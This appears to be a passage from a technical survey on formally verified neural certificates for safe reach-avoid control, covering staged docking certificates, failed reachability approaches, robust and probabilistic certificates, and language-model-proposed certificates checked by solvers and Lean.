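To go beyond 3 metres, Mandal and colleagues combine several certificates, each with its own controller. The first controller brings the deputy to the chief from a small area. The second starts from a larger area and only has to bring the deputy into the set where the first certificate is at most β, from which the first controller can bring it to the chief. A third can then bring the deputy into the second's set, and so on.

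This is backward reasoning from the goal, like the iteration from W₀ to W₁ and W₂, except that one stage can cover many time steps.

They used five stages to verify a starting area from −11 to 11 metres along each axis. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. In their experiments, every attempt at a stage after the first succeeded. The certificates prove both safety and docking, although in simulation safety had been much harder to achieve than docking with small networks.

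### Reachable sets and grids that gave no proof

Mandal and colleagues also tried three reachability methods on the docking task, and none produced a guarantee.

The forward method computes outer sets of the deputy's future states, k steps at a time, until one lies inside the goal. The researchers could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal.

The backward method starts from the goal and works back k steps at a time, computing inner approximations of the must-predecessors. The difficulty was finding large enough sets, a problem that BURNS and FABRIC later addressed on other systems.

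The third method used a finite abstraction, a graph of cells with one-step edges. If the graph had no cycles and no path out of the region, every run would reach the goal. To handle self-loops, the team made cells in which one velocity component never changed sign, so the deputy could not stay in them forever. Where a component did change sign, they made the velocity range very narrow, so the deputy would soon leave that range.

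The longer cycles remained, and splitting the cells revealed more of them. Every cell had a path out of the region. In one example, the deputy heads toward the chief for three cells, but the graph then allows one velocity component to change sign, and the path leads away. The team calls such paths spurious because they can appear in the graph even when the real deputy always docks. The team also found the controller's behaviour hardest to predict at speeds near zero, especially close to the chief.

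The cell sizes help explain the problem. One cell in that example is about 1.56 metres wide and covers horizontal speeds from 0.0002 to 0.088 metres per second. At a constant speed, the deputy could take from 18 seconds to more than two hours to cross it. The graph treats all these states alike, whereas V can assign a different value to each one.

### When the model is slightly wrong

The docking certificates assume that the deputy follows its equations exactly. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) strengthens the third condition so that V must fall by ε at every state within δ of the predicted next state. The same proof then works for any disturbance of size δ or less.

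An ordinary certificate already tolerates some disturbance. If V has Lipschitz constant L, a disturbance of size δ can raise the next value of V by at most Lδ, so V still falls if δ is less than ε/L. With L = 1 and a proven fall of ε = 10⁻⁷, this argument would cover only disturbances smaller than 10⁻⁷.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to improve on this: training against the worst nearby state they could find, requiring an extra fall of Lδ, and limiting the size of the network's weights to reduce L. On docking and an inverted pendulum, their methods increased the disturbance they could certify by up to 4.6 times. Under strong disturbances, the success rate in simulation rose by up to 2.4 times.

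### When only a probability is possible

Some kinds of noise have no upper limit, so no controller can guarantee arrival. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train certificates for systems in continuous time with this kind of noise. Their function V must satisfy these conditions:

- V is never negative, and is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
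- Outside the goal and the unsafe set, the expected rate of change of V is negative.

The system then reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β. To see why, let p be the probability that it enters the unsafe set first. The expected value of V is at most 1 at the start and cannot rise before the run ends. At the end it is at least pβ, because V is at least β in the unsafe set and never negative elsewhere. So p is at most 1/β, and a guarantee of 95% requires β = 20. The run must also end, and it does if the expected rate of change of V is always below −c, because the average time until the system enters the goal or the unsafe set is then at most 1/c.

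The expected rate of change depends on V's curvature as well as its slope, because the effects of random movements in opposite directions do not cancel where V is curved. ReLU networks have zero curvature everywhere except at their corners, where it is undefined, so Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid functions instead.

They also build verification into the training. They divide the state space into cells, bound V and its expected rate of change over each cell, and add up the worst possible violations to form the loss. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so no separate verifier is needed. During training, they split cells where the bounds are too loose and merge neighbouring cells that pass easily. The same loss can also train the controller.

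With this method, they trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with two or three state variables, and guaranteed a 95% probability of safe arrival for each. Every simulated run succeeded. The hardest system, a tilt-rotor aircraft that had to change from near-hover to forward flight, took almost 23 hours of computation.

For given controllers, the method worked with up to five state variables, but its running time grew quickly. On one family of test systems, it took 11 minutes with three variables, 71 minutes with four and nearly 32 hours with five. An earlier method ran out of memory with three variables.

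For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at random states and adjust only the last layer of V, which reduces training to a linear program. A ten-variable system took about 94 seconds with a million samples. The conditions then hold, with very high confidence, everywhere except in a region containing about 0.01% of the sampling distribution. The certificate gives a 0.999994 probability of arrival, but this figure is valid only if the conditions also hold in that region. Even a small region could trap many runs if their paths lead into it.

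### Certificates written by language models

A certificate can also be a short formula instead of a neural network. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a formula for V and, where necessary, one for the controller. Automatic solvers check each condition and return counterexamples, which the model uses to improve its proposal. If the solvers cannot settle a condition, a second agent tries to prove it in Lean, a proof checker.

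This produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, the solvers alone could not complete the proof. The problems concern stability and safety, so none is a reach-avoid task like docking. A reach-avoid certificate must satisfy inequalities of the same kind, but for a neural network controller, every proof about the next step would also have to include the network.
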